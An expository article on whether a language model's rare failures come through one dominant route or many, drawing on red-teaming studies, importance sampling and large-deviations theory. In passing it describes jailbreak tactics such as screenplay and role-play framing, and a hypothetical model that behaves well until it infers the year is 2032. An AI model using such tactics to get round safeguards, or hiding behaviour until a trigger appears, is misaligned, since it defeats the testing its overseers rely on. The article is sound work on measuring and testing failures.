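# Do rare AI failures happen in one most likely way or through many routes?

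## What counts as one way for a model to fail

A language model is a neural network that writes text in reply to a piece of text called the prompt. Developers train these models to avoid certain outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon or a command that wipes a customer's database, and the training mostly succeeds. Testers look for the remaining failures by attacking the model, which is called red teaming, and they usually find some. Whether these failures resemble the ones they miss depends on how rare events come about. According to large-deviations theory, a branch of probability theory, a rare event in many random systems almost always happens in the most likely of the ways it could. It is unclear whether neural networks are among those systems.

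A model that fails once in a million uses will produce one harmful output a day on average if it receives a million queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Suppose a tester discovers that this model will answer a forbidden request if it is written as a scene from a screenplay, and the developer retrains the model until the trick stops working. If screenplays accounted for 95% of the failure probability, the model now fails once in 20 million uses. If they accounted for 5%, it fails about once in 1.05 million, a change too small to notice in the daily count. The tester can't distinguish these cases by looking at the screenplay failure. More testing on an ordinary scale does not help much, since a million random trials would produce one failure on average, and one failure does not show how many causes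 there are. A still rarer failure may not appear at all. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay old ChatGPT conversations through an unreleased model, and they expect a simulation of 1 million conversations to miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

### Failures and the inputs that lead to them

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set the problem up with three ingredients. An input $x$ arrives with a probability given by a distribution $D$. The model $M$ turns it into an output $M(x)$. A test $C$ returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour in question and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure is then

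$$P_{\text{fail}} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big(C(M(x)) = 1\big).$$

The *failure set* is the set of all inputs for which the test returns 1 or, if the model's outputs are random, all input-output pairs that show the behaviour. It depends only on the model and the test, but its probability also depends on the *input distribution*, $D$. For example, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the chance of extremely long or repetitive answers using prompts generated with the help of a second language model. Their estimates for the same target model varied substantially with the choice of that second model.

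Which way of failing is most likely also depends on the input distribution $D$. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team as its own input distribution, a process that produces inputs and has some probability of hitting the failure set on each attempt. The red team's most common finding is then the most likely failure on the red team's inputs, but it may hardly ever occur among paying customers. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the extreme case of a model that behaves well until it infers from the documents it is given that the year is 2032. This failure has almost no probability on today's documents but could have nearly all of the probability a few years later, with no change to the model.

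### Which prompt arrives, and which output follows

A rate of one in a million can come about because one prompt in a million always produces the bad output. It can also come about because every prompt produces it one time in a million. Language models normally choose each word, or more exactly each *token* (a word or piece of a word), at random from a list of weighted candidates, so the same prompt can get a refusal on Monday and a recipe on Tuesday. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that one fixed prompt produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Write it $e(x)$. The overall probability of failure averages it over the prompts that arrive:

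$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x D(x)\, e(x).$$

Researchers often remove one of the two sources of chance. Wu and Hilton make the model always pick its top-ranked token, so only the prompt is random. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold the prompt fixed and study the outputs. Even the small model GPT-2 has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs. The most likely failure is therefore a prompt in Wu and Hilton's setting and an output in Yang and colleagues', and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

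Tests that sample a single output per prompt can miss most of the second source. Angell and colleagues gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its top-ranked token. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests when the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each.

Hilton observes that chance in the input and chance in the model's own choices can be combined mathematically into a single distribution, by treating the model's random choices as extra random bits supplied alongside the input. The distinction still matters to a developer, because an input filter can block one prompt that always fails but has no particular prompt to block when the failure is spread thinly over all of them.

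### Routes depend on the grouping rule

A *route* is a group of failures that share a cause under a stated grouping rule, and a *dominant route* is one that accounts for most of the total probability of failure. The number of routes depends on the grouping rule. For example, suppose 500 wordings of a request all ask the model to play a character with no scruples. This is a common kind of *jailbreak*, an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Grouping the wordings by exact text gives 500 routes, while grouping them by tactic gives one. Grouping by internal mechanism might put role-play and requests written in code in the same route, if both work by keeping the network from detecting that the request is harmful.

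In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates, each with roughly 100,000 variants, and collected the errors that three fairly small models made across all the variants. In one template, a juggler has some balls, a fraction of which are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. For gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model run with low reasoning effort, about 82% of the errors on this template occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7. Those errors form one dominant route if they are grouped by the blue fraction, but many separate routes, each a single variant among roughly 100,000, if they are grouped by exact text. The other two models had templates in which a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of the errors.

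Two choices in the experiment favoured striking cases like these. Kim and colleagues counted an error only if the model got the answer wrong in a majority vote over repeated attempts, which filters out random slips, and the errors became more concentrated as they added votes. They also left out combinations of model and template with too few errors to measure, so the rarest failures are missing. Even among the combinations they kept, the concentration of errors varied a good deal. They measured how far the errors departed from an even spread over a parameter's values, on a scale where 0 is perfectly even and values near 1 are extremely lopsided. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the most lopsided parameter scored 0.98 in one template and 0.21 in another.

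Merging two routes can never lower the largest route's share of failures, so a coarse enough grouping rule will always produce a dominant route. Counting each distinct prompt as its own route will almost never produce one, unless the prompts are very short. Anyone claiming that one route dominates should therefore state the grouping rule, and preferably choose it before looking at the failures. Grouping by tactic and grouping by mechanism can also divide the failures differently, with neither a subdivision of the other, because one tactic can work through several mechanisms and several tactics can exploit the same one.

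### The likeliest route may cause few of the failures

The claim that a model "really only fails in one way" could mean that one route has most of the failure probability. A tester would need this to be true to stop after a single repair. But the evidence may show only that one route is likelier than any other single route, which is much weaker. Or it may show that many failing inputs share one mechanism, which is a claim about causes and doesn't involve probabilities. Ten thousand strings of gibberish might exploit the same quirk of the network and together add less to the failure probability than one ordinary failing question that customers ask every day. A shared mechanism is a dominant route only when routes are grouped by mechanism and the inputs that share it have most of the failure probability.

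The *effective number of routes* puts a figure on the difference. Assign every failure to exactly one route, let $P_i$ be the probability of route $i$, and let $s_i = P_i / P_{\text{fail}}$ be its share of the total. Then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

The result is 1 when one route accounts for all failures and $K$ when $K$ routes have equal shares. Ecologists use the same formula to count species, giving more weight to common ones. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two failures, drawn independently, belong to the same route.

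Now let one route, call it A, have probability $10^{-6}$, and let 10,000 other routes have probability $10^{-9}$ each. A is a thousand times likelier than any of its rivals. But the rivals add up to $10^{-5}$, so the total is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, and A's share of it is 1/11, or about 9%. Each rival has a share of 1/11,000. The effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{(1/11)^2 + 10{,}000 \times (1/11{,}000)^2} \approx \frac{1}{0.00826 + 0.00008} \approx 120.$$

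A is the most likely way for this model to fail, but about 91% of its failures happen in other ways. Finding and fixing A lowers the failure rate from 11 in a million to 10 in a million.

The effective number is 120 largely because of A. Squaring gives more weight to large shares, so A contributes nearly all of the sum in the denominator. Removing A raises the effective number to 10,000, even though the model becomes slightly safer. The effective number measures how failures are spread, not how many there are, so it is best read alongside the total probability and the largest share.

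### Estimating the total and finding the routes

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars have long separated some of these tasks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the total probability of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that methods that search for individual failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the total probability because this produces a whole distribution of failures, which also shows the most likely one.

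A good estimate of the total failure probability can leave most routes unseen. Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018) gives the rule that estimating a probability $\varepsilon$ to within about 10% by plain sampling takes roughly $100/\varepsilon$ samples. For the model with route A and its 10,000 rivals, that is some 9 million runs. They would yield about 100 failures, around 9 from A and 91 from the rivals, nearly all from different routes. The tester would know the total quite well but would have seen fewer than 100 of the 10,001 routes. The number of routes seen only once gives some indication of how much remains unseen. The opposite gap is just as common in red teaming. Yang and colleagues note that finding an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs.

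For a probability of $10^{-9}$, Owen's rule requires $10^{11}$ samples, which is too many for a large model. *Importance sampling* needs fewer because it draws from a different distribution, the *proposal*, under which failures are common, and then reweights the results to correct for the change. Let $p(z)$ be the probability of a run $z$ (a prompt, an output or both) in normal use, let $q(z)$ be its probability under the proposal, and let $f(z)$ be 1 if the run is a failure and 0 otherwise. With $n$ runs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ drawn from $q$, the estimate is
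$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{w(z_1) f(z_1) + \dots + w(z_n) f(z_n)}{n}, \quad \text{where the weight } w(z) \text{ is } p(z)/q(z).$$
If a failing run has probability $10^{-6}$ in normal use and one half under the proposal, its weight is $2 \times 10^{-6}$. It turns up in half of the runs on average, so it contributes an average of $10^{-6}$ to the estimate, which matches its probability in normal use. The estimate is right on average provided that $q$ gives some probability to every failing run that $p$ can produce. The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their probabilities in normal use, and every draw would then give exactly the right answer. Nobody can build it directly, because its formula contains the probability being estimated.

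The number of routes matters here because a proposal can be good at reaching one route and poor at reaching the others. If a tester builds a proposal around route A and it never samples the 10,000 rivals, the estimate will settle at $10^{-6}$, which is eleven times too low. If the proposal samples the rivals very rarely, the formula is still correct on average, but almost every experiment gives an estimate that is too low, and an occasional one gives an estimate that is far too high. Owen shows the effect with only two routes. The event is that at least one of two independent, normally distributed numbers exceeds 6, and a standard method for improving the proposal step by step drifts towards one of the two numbers and gives an estimate of about half the true probability. Yang and colleagues warn of the same problem in language models, where training a proposal to fail more often can concentrate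 it on a few easily discovered outputs. As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues mix some of the original distribution back into the proposal. This caps the weight $p/q$ that any single run can receive, though it does not make a missed route any easier to find.

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of failure from the structure of the network, without needing any examples of failure. In its illustration, an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active together. If each feature is active one time in a hundred, independently of the others, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-40}$. In the group's experiments, such methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

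## What large-deviations theory proves, and when it applies

The mathematician Frank den Hollander states the main idea in his textbook *Large Deviations* (2000): "Any large deviation is done in the least unlikely of all the unlikely ways." The statistician David Steinsaltz gives an example in Nautilus' *How to Build a Probability Microscope*. A network serves telephone users and video gamers. Each group needs 10,000 lines on average, but every gamer takes up five lines at once. The company installs 21,000 lines, and the network still overloads for several minutes a week. A surge in phone calls, a surge in gaming or any mixture of the two could cause an overload. In nearly every overload, though, the gamers are using about 8% more lines than usual, which is roughly 800 of the 1,000 extra lines it takes to fill the network. Other mixtures are so much less likely that an engineer would hardly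 ever see one.

### Why one route takes over

Suppose a system can fail by any of $K$ routes, no two of which can happen together, and that route $k$ has a probability of about $e^{-N I_k}$. Here $I_k$ is a fixed positive cost, and $N$ is a number that makes every route rarer as it grows, such as the size of the system. *Sanov’s Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, divides the probability of one route by the total to get the chance that a failure came about in that way:

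$$\Pr(\text{route } k \mid \text{failure}) \approx \frac{e^{-N I_k}}{e^{-N I_1} + \dots + e^{-N I_K}}.$$

If route 1 has the smallest $I_j$, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-N I_1}$ turns the first term in the denominator into 1. Each of the other terms becomes $e^{-N(I_j - I_1)}$, which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows because $I_j$ is larger than $I_1$. The share of route 1 therefore tends to 1, and the share of every other route tends to 0. For example, if there are two routes with $I_1 = 1$ and $I_2 = 1.2$, route 1 is about 7 times as likely as route 2 when $N$ is 10, and about 485 million times as likely when $N$ is 100.

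This argument needs a fixed number of routes whose probabilities all shrink exponentially as $N$ grows, with one shrinking more slowly than the rest. Rarity alone does not make one route dominate. If there are only two routes and each has a probability of $10^{-30}$, each produces half of the failures, even though both are far too rare for a tester to observe.

### The rate function

Most random systems have a continuous range of outcomes and not a short list of routes. The *rate function* $I(s)$ gives the exponential cost of each outcome $s$. A random quantity $S_n$ satisfies the *large-deviations principle* if, for any reasonably well-behaved set of outcomes $B$,

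$$\lim_{n \to \infty} -\frac{1}{n} \ln \Pr(S_n \in B) = \min_{s \in B} I(s).$$

The probability of the whole set thus decays at the same rate as that of its most likely member. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the Laplace principle, by which a sum of exponentials is about as large as its largest term. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) describes the result as arithmetic in which taking the minimum replaces addition.

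"About as large" is a loose standard, because dividing by $n$ removes any factor that grows more slowly than an exponential. Even a constant factor of a million makes no difference to the limit. The principle therefore determines how fast a probability falls as $n$ grows, but not the probability itself.

Harald Cramér, a statistician who worked on insurance claims, proved the first theorem of this kind in 1938. It concerns the average $S_n$ of $n$ independent draws of the same random number $X$. Define

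$$\lambda(k) = \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{kX}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all values of $X$. If $\lambda(k)$ is finite for $k$ near zero, then for any level $a$ above the mean,

$$\Pr(S_n \geq a) \approx e^{-n I(a)}, \qquad I(a) = \max_k \,[\,ka - \lambda(k)\,].$$

Multiplying the probability of each value $x$ by $e^{kx}$, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a *tilted* distribution that favours large values. The best $k$ moves the mean to $a$. Each additional draw then multiplies the probability that the original draws look like draws from the tilted distribution by roughly $e^{-I(a)}$.

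The Gärtner-Ellis theorem drops the requirement that the draws be independent. It replaces $\lambda(k)$ with the limit of $\frac{1}{n} \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{nkS_n}]$ as $n$ grows. If this limit exists and is a smooth function of $k$, the same formula gives the rate function. For example, Burenev and colleagues analyze a coin that tends to repeat its last result. The average of its tosses still satisfies the large-deviation principle, but an average far from one half is more likely than with independent tosses, because long runs of heads or tails are more likely.

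*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) states the theorem in a form that suits failure sets. Let $X_\gamma$ be a list of random numbers whose distribution depends on a parameter $\gamma$, and let the system fail when $X_\gamma / \gamma$ falls in a fixed set $E$. Under the theorem's conditions, the probability of failure decays like $e^{-\gamma I(E)}$ as $\gamma$ grows, where $I(E)$ is the lowest value on $E$ of the rate function, which is larger at less likely points.

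### Eighty heads in a hundred tosses

For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, Cramér's formula gives

$$I(s) = s\,\big[\ln s - \ln p\big] + (1-s)\,\big[\ln(1-s) - \ln(1-p)\big],$$

where $s$ is the fraction of heads. With a fair coin and $s = 0.8$, the cost is about 0.193 per toss. The resulting estimate for 80 or more heads in 100 tosses is $e^{-19.3}$, or about $4.3 \times 10^{-9}$. The exact probability is $5.6 \times 10^{-10}$, nearly eight times lower, so the missing factors can matter a good deal at $n = 100$.

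The prediction about how the event happens is more accurate. Of all the cases with 80 or more heads, about 76% have exactly 80 and another 19% have 81. As the number of tosses grows, the share with the minimum number of heads tends to 75%, not 100%, because each additional head makes the outcome about a quarter as likely. But the *fraction* of heads does concentrate near 80%. Among runs of 1,000 tosses with at least 800 heads, fewer than one in a million has more than 810.

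A hundred tosses can produce exactly 80 heads in about $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ different orders, all equally likely. Grouping the cases by the number of heads therefore gives one dominant route, while grouping them by exact sequence gives more than $10^{20}$ routes with equal shares. Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, writes the rate function for fair random bits in a way that separates the two levels:

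$$I(s) = \ln 2 - H(s), \qquad H(s) = -s \ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s).$$

The first term, $\ln 2$ (about 0.693), is the negative log-probability per toss of any particular sequence, whether it contains 80 heads or 100. The second term, $H(s)$, is the *entropy*, the exponential rate at which the number of arrangements grows with the number of tosses. It is about 0.500 at 80% heads and zero at 100% heads. Eighty heads are more likely than 100 only because more sequences contain 80 heads.

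### Making two failure regions rarer

Suppose a system's input is a list of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails in two regions, each beyond a flat boundary. One boundary is at distance 4 from the average input, and the other is at distance 4.5 in a different direction. The probability that the input falls in a region at distance $d$ is roughly $e^{-d^2/2}$ times a factor that changes more slowly with $d$.

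The nearer region has a probability of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ and the farther one $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, so their shares of the failures are about 9 to 1. Doubling both distances, or equivalently halving the spread of the inputs, makes the shares about 5,500 to 1. The ratio grows because $d^2/2$ quadruples for each region, from 8 to 32 and from 10.1 to 40.5, so the gap between the two values also quadruples.

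Ten regions at distance 4.5, each in its own direction, would together slightly outweigh the one at distance 4. They would no longer do so after the doubling:

| Failure regions | Share of the nearest region | Its share after all distances double |
|---|---|---|
| One at 4, one at 4.5 | 90% | 99.98% |
| One at 4, ten at 4.5 | 48% | 99.8% |

The total probability in the first row falls from about 1 in 28,000 to about 1 in $1.6 \times 10^{15}$. At the first level, already rare by the standards of ordinary testing, a developer who repaired only the nearer region would leave a tenth of the failures in place. At the second, about 5,500 regions at the greater distance would together be as probable as the nearer one.

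### Ties, large numbers of routes and heavy tails

If the probabilities of two routes shrink at the same exponential rate, increasing $N$ does not make either route exponentially more likely than the other. A fair coin is as likely to produce 80 or more tails as 80 or more heads, so the event "at least 80 tosses agree" splits evenly between the two, however long the sequence and its threshold become. Touchette (2011), in *A basic introduction to large deviations*, notes that the Laplace step assumes a single largest term. With a tie, each route's share depends on the slower factors that vanish from the limit. If the rates differ by only 0.001, the likelier route is just 2.7 times as likely as the other at $N = 1{,}000$, and $N$ has to reach about 6,900 before the ratio is 1,000 to 1.

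The number of routes can also grow exponentially with $N$. Suppose one route has probability $e^{-N}$, and $e^{0.5N}$ others have probability $e^{-1.3N}$ each. At $N = 20$, the first route has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Each of the roughly 22,000 others is about 400 times less likely than the first, but together they are about 55 times more likely. This ratio increases with $N$, because the group's total probability is $e^{-0.8N}$. The most likely kind of failure is therefore the one with the lowest rate minus entropy, as in the coin example. For the group, the rate is 1.3, from the probability of each route, and the entropy is 0.5, from the number of routes. If the 22,000 routes share a cause, a tester can count them as one route and the principle holds for groups. If they have nothing in common that one repair could address, the tester faces thousands of separate routes,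 each with a small probability. This exception matters for language models because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

Cramér's theorem also fails for *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Its formula requires the average of $e^{kX}$ to be finite for some positive $k$, and for these distributions it is infinite. Kerriou and Mörters (2022), in *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs*, contrast how a sum of many random terms becomes unusually large in each case. With light tails, all the terms contribute a little more than usual, whereas with heavy tails, one term is very large and the rest behave normally. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes the case of two terms from a standard family of distributions. When their sum is very large,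 light-tailed terms contribute about half each, but with heavy tails almost the whole sum comes from one term, which is equally likely to be either of the two.

For $N$ independent heavy-tailed terms, Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel (2026), in *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables*, cite the rule

$$\Pr(X_1 + \dots + X_N > t) \approx N \Pr(X_1 > t) \quad \text{for large } t.$$

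The factor $N$ counts the terms that could make the jump. Nearly all failures come from a single big jump, but each of the $N$ terms is equally likely to make it, so repairing the component that jumped last time removes $1/N$ of the risk.

More complicated failures may need several jumps. Gantert and colleagues show that, for a class of heavy-tailed distributions, if $k$ different totals must all be too large at once, typically at most $k$ of the random terms make the jumps. In *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2023), the number of jumps a failure requires replaces the minimum of the rate function.

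Kerriou and Mörters also give an example in which the same event looks concentrated or spread out depending on how one counts. In their random network, each node sends links to all nodes within a random distance of it. When the network has far more links than expected, a small fixed number of nodes send nearly all of the excess. If one instead counts the links by the node that receives them, no node has more than a tiny share.

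When inputs have heavy tails, failures can become rarer without concentrating in one route. Suppose that each of two independent inputs exceeds a level $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and that the system fails when the first exceeds 4,000 or the second exceeds 4,500. About 56% of failures then come through the first route. Doubling both thresholds makes failure a quarter as likely but leaves that share at 56%. With normally distributed inputs, doubling the thresholds changed the ratio between the routes from 9:1 to 5,500:1.

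### The likeliest failure is not a typical one

Even when one region contains nearly all the failure probability, the most likely point in that region can be far from most of the failures there. For example, a system might take 1,000 independent standard normal numbers as input and fail when the first number exceeds 4. The most likely failing input has a 4 in the first position and zeros everywhere else. Across all failing inputs, the first number averages about 4.2, and the other 999 vary as they do in any ordinary input. A typical failure is about 32 units from the most likely one, which is eight times the distance between the most likely failure and the average input. Probability density is highest at the most likely point, but the space near that point is so small that hardly any failures fall there.

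Discrete sequences behave the same way. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence with at least 80 heads in 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 3,300 times as probable as any particular sequence with exactly 80 heads. But it accounts for only about 4 in $10^{18}$ of the cases with at least 80 heads, because so many sequences have 80 heads or slightly more.

The tilted distribution better describes what one would see. Burenev and colleagues consider drawing many sequences of normally distributed numbers with mean $\mu$ and keeping only those whose average is some unusual value $s$. As the sequences get longer, the ones they keep look like ordinary draws with mean $s$ and the original spread, not like the likeliest such sequence, in which every number equals $s$. The effect appears even in short sequences. The *Sanov’s Theorem* notes simulate sets of ten random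 numbers between 0 and 1 and keep those whose average is above 0.7. The numbers in the kept sets closely follow the tilted distribution.

So a search for a language model's single most probable harmful answer may return something quite unlike the harmful answers that users receive. The most probable failure is still useful if it reveals what the failures have in common, such as the large first number in the example with 1,000 inputs. The tester then has to find out which of its features matter.

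### Does a trained network have anything that goes to a limit?

All of these theorems concern a sequence of problems in which some parameter grows without bound or shrinks towards zero. A trained network has fixed weights and, for a given input distribution and test, a single probability of failure. Bai and colleagues introduce $\gamma$ as a modelling choice so that they can define a rate of decay. Anyone who applies the theory to a trained network has to choose a similar parameter and then ask whether its actual value for that network is close enough to the limit for the theory to apply.

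**Noise.** Suppose normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel of an image that a classifier labels correctly. If the nearest misclassified image is at distance $d$, the probability of an error falls roughly like $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ as $\sigma$ shrinks, and the errors gather near the closest part of the failure set unless several parts are equally close. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) uses the same small-noise limit for power grids. *Large Deviations* (Varadhan, 2008) applies it to systems that change over time. A ball in a valley, pushed by very small random forces, will almost always leave over the lowest mountain pass, and its route out will look planned. For the classifier, the limit is informative only if the real noise is small compared with the differences in how far the parts of the failure set are from the original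 image.

Language models have a comparable setting called the *temperature*, written $T$. The model gives each candidate token a score, and the software divides the scores by $T$ before turning them into probabilities. A token whose score is $g$ below the best one is then $e^{-g/T}$ times as likely as the best one. At low temperatures, the probability of a complete answer is about $e^{-G/T}$, where $G$ is the sum of these gaps over all its tokens. A fixed prompt and a maximum answer length allow only finitely many answers, so the derivation with $K$ routes applies with $N = 1/T$. As the temperature falls to zero, the harmful answer with the smallest total gap accounts for nearly all of the probability of a harmful answer, unless there is a tie. At a temperature of 1, $N$ is only 1, and the number of possible answers is enormous. The limit describes a model that almost always picks its top-ranked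 token, and the same model may fail in different ways at the temperature its users get.

**Network width and input dimension.** Several theorems treat neural networks as they become infinitely wide, including those in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (2026) and *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026). The weights are random and the inputs are fixed. The theorems give the exponential rate at which the probability of drawing an unusual *network* shrinks as width grows. In the convolutional case, this rate is a sum of terms from the separate layers. The theorems do not identify which unusual *input* will make one trained network fail. Letting the input dimension grow would require a different network at each size, and the routes to failure could then change or multiply.

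**Text length.** A model that reads only a limited number of preceding tokens is formally a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. Here the state is all the text in the model's window. For a Markov chain with finitely many states, Burenev and colleagues derive the rate function of a long-run average from the largest eigenvalue of a modified table of transition probabilities. In principle this covers failures such as an unusually high proportion of insults in a very long text. But with 50,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000, the chain has about $10^{4{,}699}$ states, and the limiting result may become accurate only for texts much longer than anyone would read.

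Many serious failures do not depend on an average. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a destructive command at each token, the chance that it writes one somewhere in 1,000 tokens is about one in a thousand. The failure becomes more likely as the text gets longer, but the theorems apply only to failures that become less likely with length.

Runaway answers fit the theory better. Suppose a model enters two repetitive loops equally often, and at each token the first has a 1% chance of ending and the second a 2% chance. Among answers still looping after 100 tokens, the first loop is about 2.8 times as common as the second. After 1,000 tokens, it is about 26,000 times as common. For the very long answers that Eshra and colleagues studied, length could therefore act as a true $N$, with the most persistent loop as the dominant route.

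**Score threshold.** A theorem by Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, applies to a single trained network. The network's output $g(x)$ must be piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. Networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, have this property. The input $X$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and a failure is a score of at least $\gamma$. If every threshold has some chance of being exceeded, then

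$$-\ln \Pr(g(X) \geq \gamma) = (1 + o(1))\,\tfrac{1}{2}(a - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu) \quad \text{as } \gamma \to \infty.$$

Here $a$ is the most likely input that reaches the threshold, and $o(1)$ is an error that tends to zero. The expression on the right is half the squared distance from $\mu$ to $a$, measured relative to the spread of the inputs. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) uses the same kind of growing failure threshold for mechanical structures.

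This is the closest of these results to what a tester would want, but it determines only how fast the total failure probability decays. It also holds when two equally distant regions each contain half of the failures. The error term can be large too, since a 5% error in an exponent of 40 changes the probability by a factor of about seven. Finally, the result describes a threshold going to infinity, while most failures have a fixed one. For example, a classifier makes a mistake as soon as a wrong label scores higher than the right one.

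The number of flat pieces matters at a fixed threshold because different pieces can each contain a locally most likely failure, or dominating point. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Local large deviations for linear-region growth in random piecewise-linear networks* (2026) cites Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the number of pieces crossed by a straight line through the input space grows, on average, only in proportion to the number of neurons. That average is over random weights and along one line, so it does not limit how many separate failure regions a trained network has.

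The theorem by Bai and colleagues does not extend to ordinary language models. Their inputs are discrete texts, and their attention layers are not piecewise linear. Many models also rescale their internal activations just before computing the token scores, which puts a ceiling on every score. The probability of a score above that ceiling is zero, so the threshold cannot go to infinity.

Without a suitable limit, a tester can still use the arithmetic behind the theory. Suppose the most likely route is $e^{G}$ times as probable as each of $M$ others. It accounts for more than half of the failure probability only if $G$ is greater than $\ln M$. For route A and the 10,000 other routes in the earlier example, $G$ is 6.9 and $\ln M$ is 9.2, so A accounts for less than half. Lowering the noise or raising a threshold might increase $G$ faster than $\ln M$, but users would still use the model at its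 original setting.

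## Simulations of systems with several failure regions

A tester who knows all the failure regions of a simulated system can compare an estimate of the failure probability with the right answer. The tester can then measure the error that results when importance sampling covers only one region.

The method works very well when there is a single failure region. In *Rare event simulation for T-cell activation*, Lipsmeier and Baake (2009) modelled an immune cell that responds when the sum of many random signals passes a threshold. They used large-deviations theory to choose a tilted distribution that makes the sum pass the threshold often, and the simulation ran nearly 1,500 times faster than plain sampling.

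### One proposal for each dominating point

If the input is a list of independent standard normal numbers, the most likely failure is the failing input nearest the origin, $a_1$. We can draw a flat boundary through $a_1$, at right angles to the line from the origin. If every failure lies on or beyond this boundary, $a_1$ is the only dominating point. Otherwise, the failure on the near side that is closest to the origin is a second dominating point, $a_2$, with its own boundary. The process continues until every failing input $x$ lies on or beyond at least one boundary, which means $a_i^{\top}(x - a_i) \geq 0$ for some $i$.

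A failure set can have more dominating points than separate regions. For example, if a system with two inputs fails everywhere outside a regular 12-sided polygon centred on the origin, its failure set is one connected region with 12 dominating points, one at the middle of each side.

The standard recipe is to mix $r$ proposals, one centred on each of the $r$ dominating points. At an input $x$, the density of the original distribution divided by that of the proposal centred on $a_i$ is

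$$e^{-\lVert a_i \rVert^2/2 \,-\, a_i^{\top}(x - a_i)}.$$

Beyond the boundary through $a_i$, the second term in the exponent cannot raise the ratio. If each proposal makes up a fraction $1/r$ of the mixture, the weight of a failure beyond that boundary is therefore at most $r\,e^{-\lVert a_i \rVert^2/2}$. Every failure lies beyond some boundary, so no sample can have a very large weight.

### Leaving out the second region

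Suppose a system's input is a single number $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the system fails when $x$ is at least 4 or at most −4.2. The right-hand region has a probability of $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ and the left-hand one $1.33 \times 10^{-5}$, for a total of $4.50 \times 10^{-5}$. A tester who knows only about the right-hand region draws 10,000 inputs from a normal distribution centred on 4. About half of them are failures, and reweighting them gives an estimate near $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 30% too low. The standard error calculated from the samples is only about 2% of the estimate, so the true value is roughly 20 standard errors away.

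The estimator is still correct on average, but only because of draws the tester will never see. A draw lands in the left-hand region with probability about $1.2 \times 10^{-16}$, and such a draw would have a weight of at least $e^{24.8}$, or about $6 \times 10^{10}$. One of them among the 10,000 would raise the estimated probability to about 6 million. Because variance depends on the squares of the weights, these draws give the estimator a true variance of about 3.7 million per draw, compared with 0.000045 for plain sampling. The tester, who has seen none of them, calculates a variance of about $4.5 \times 10^{-9}$.

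Sampling the second region as well takes little extra work. If the tester draws half of the inputs around 4 and half around −4.2, no failing input can have a weight above 0.0007. The same number of draws, 10,000, then gives an estimate close to $4.50 \times 10^{-5}$, with a standard error of about 2.3%.

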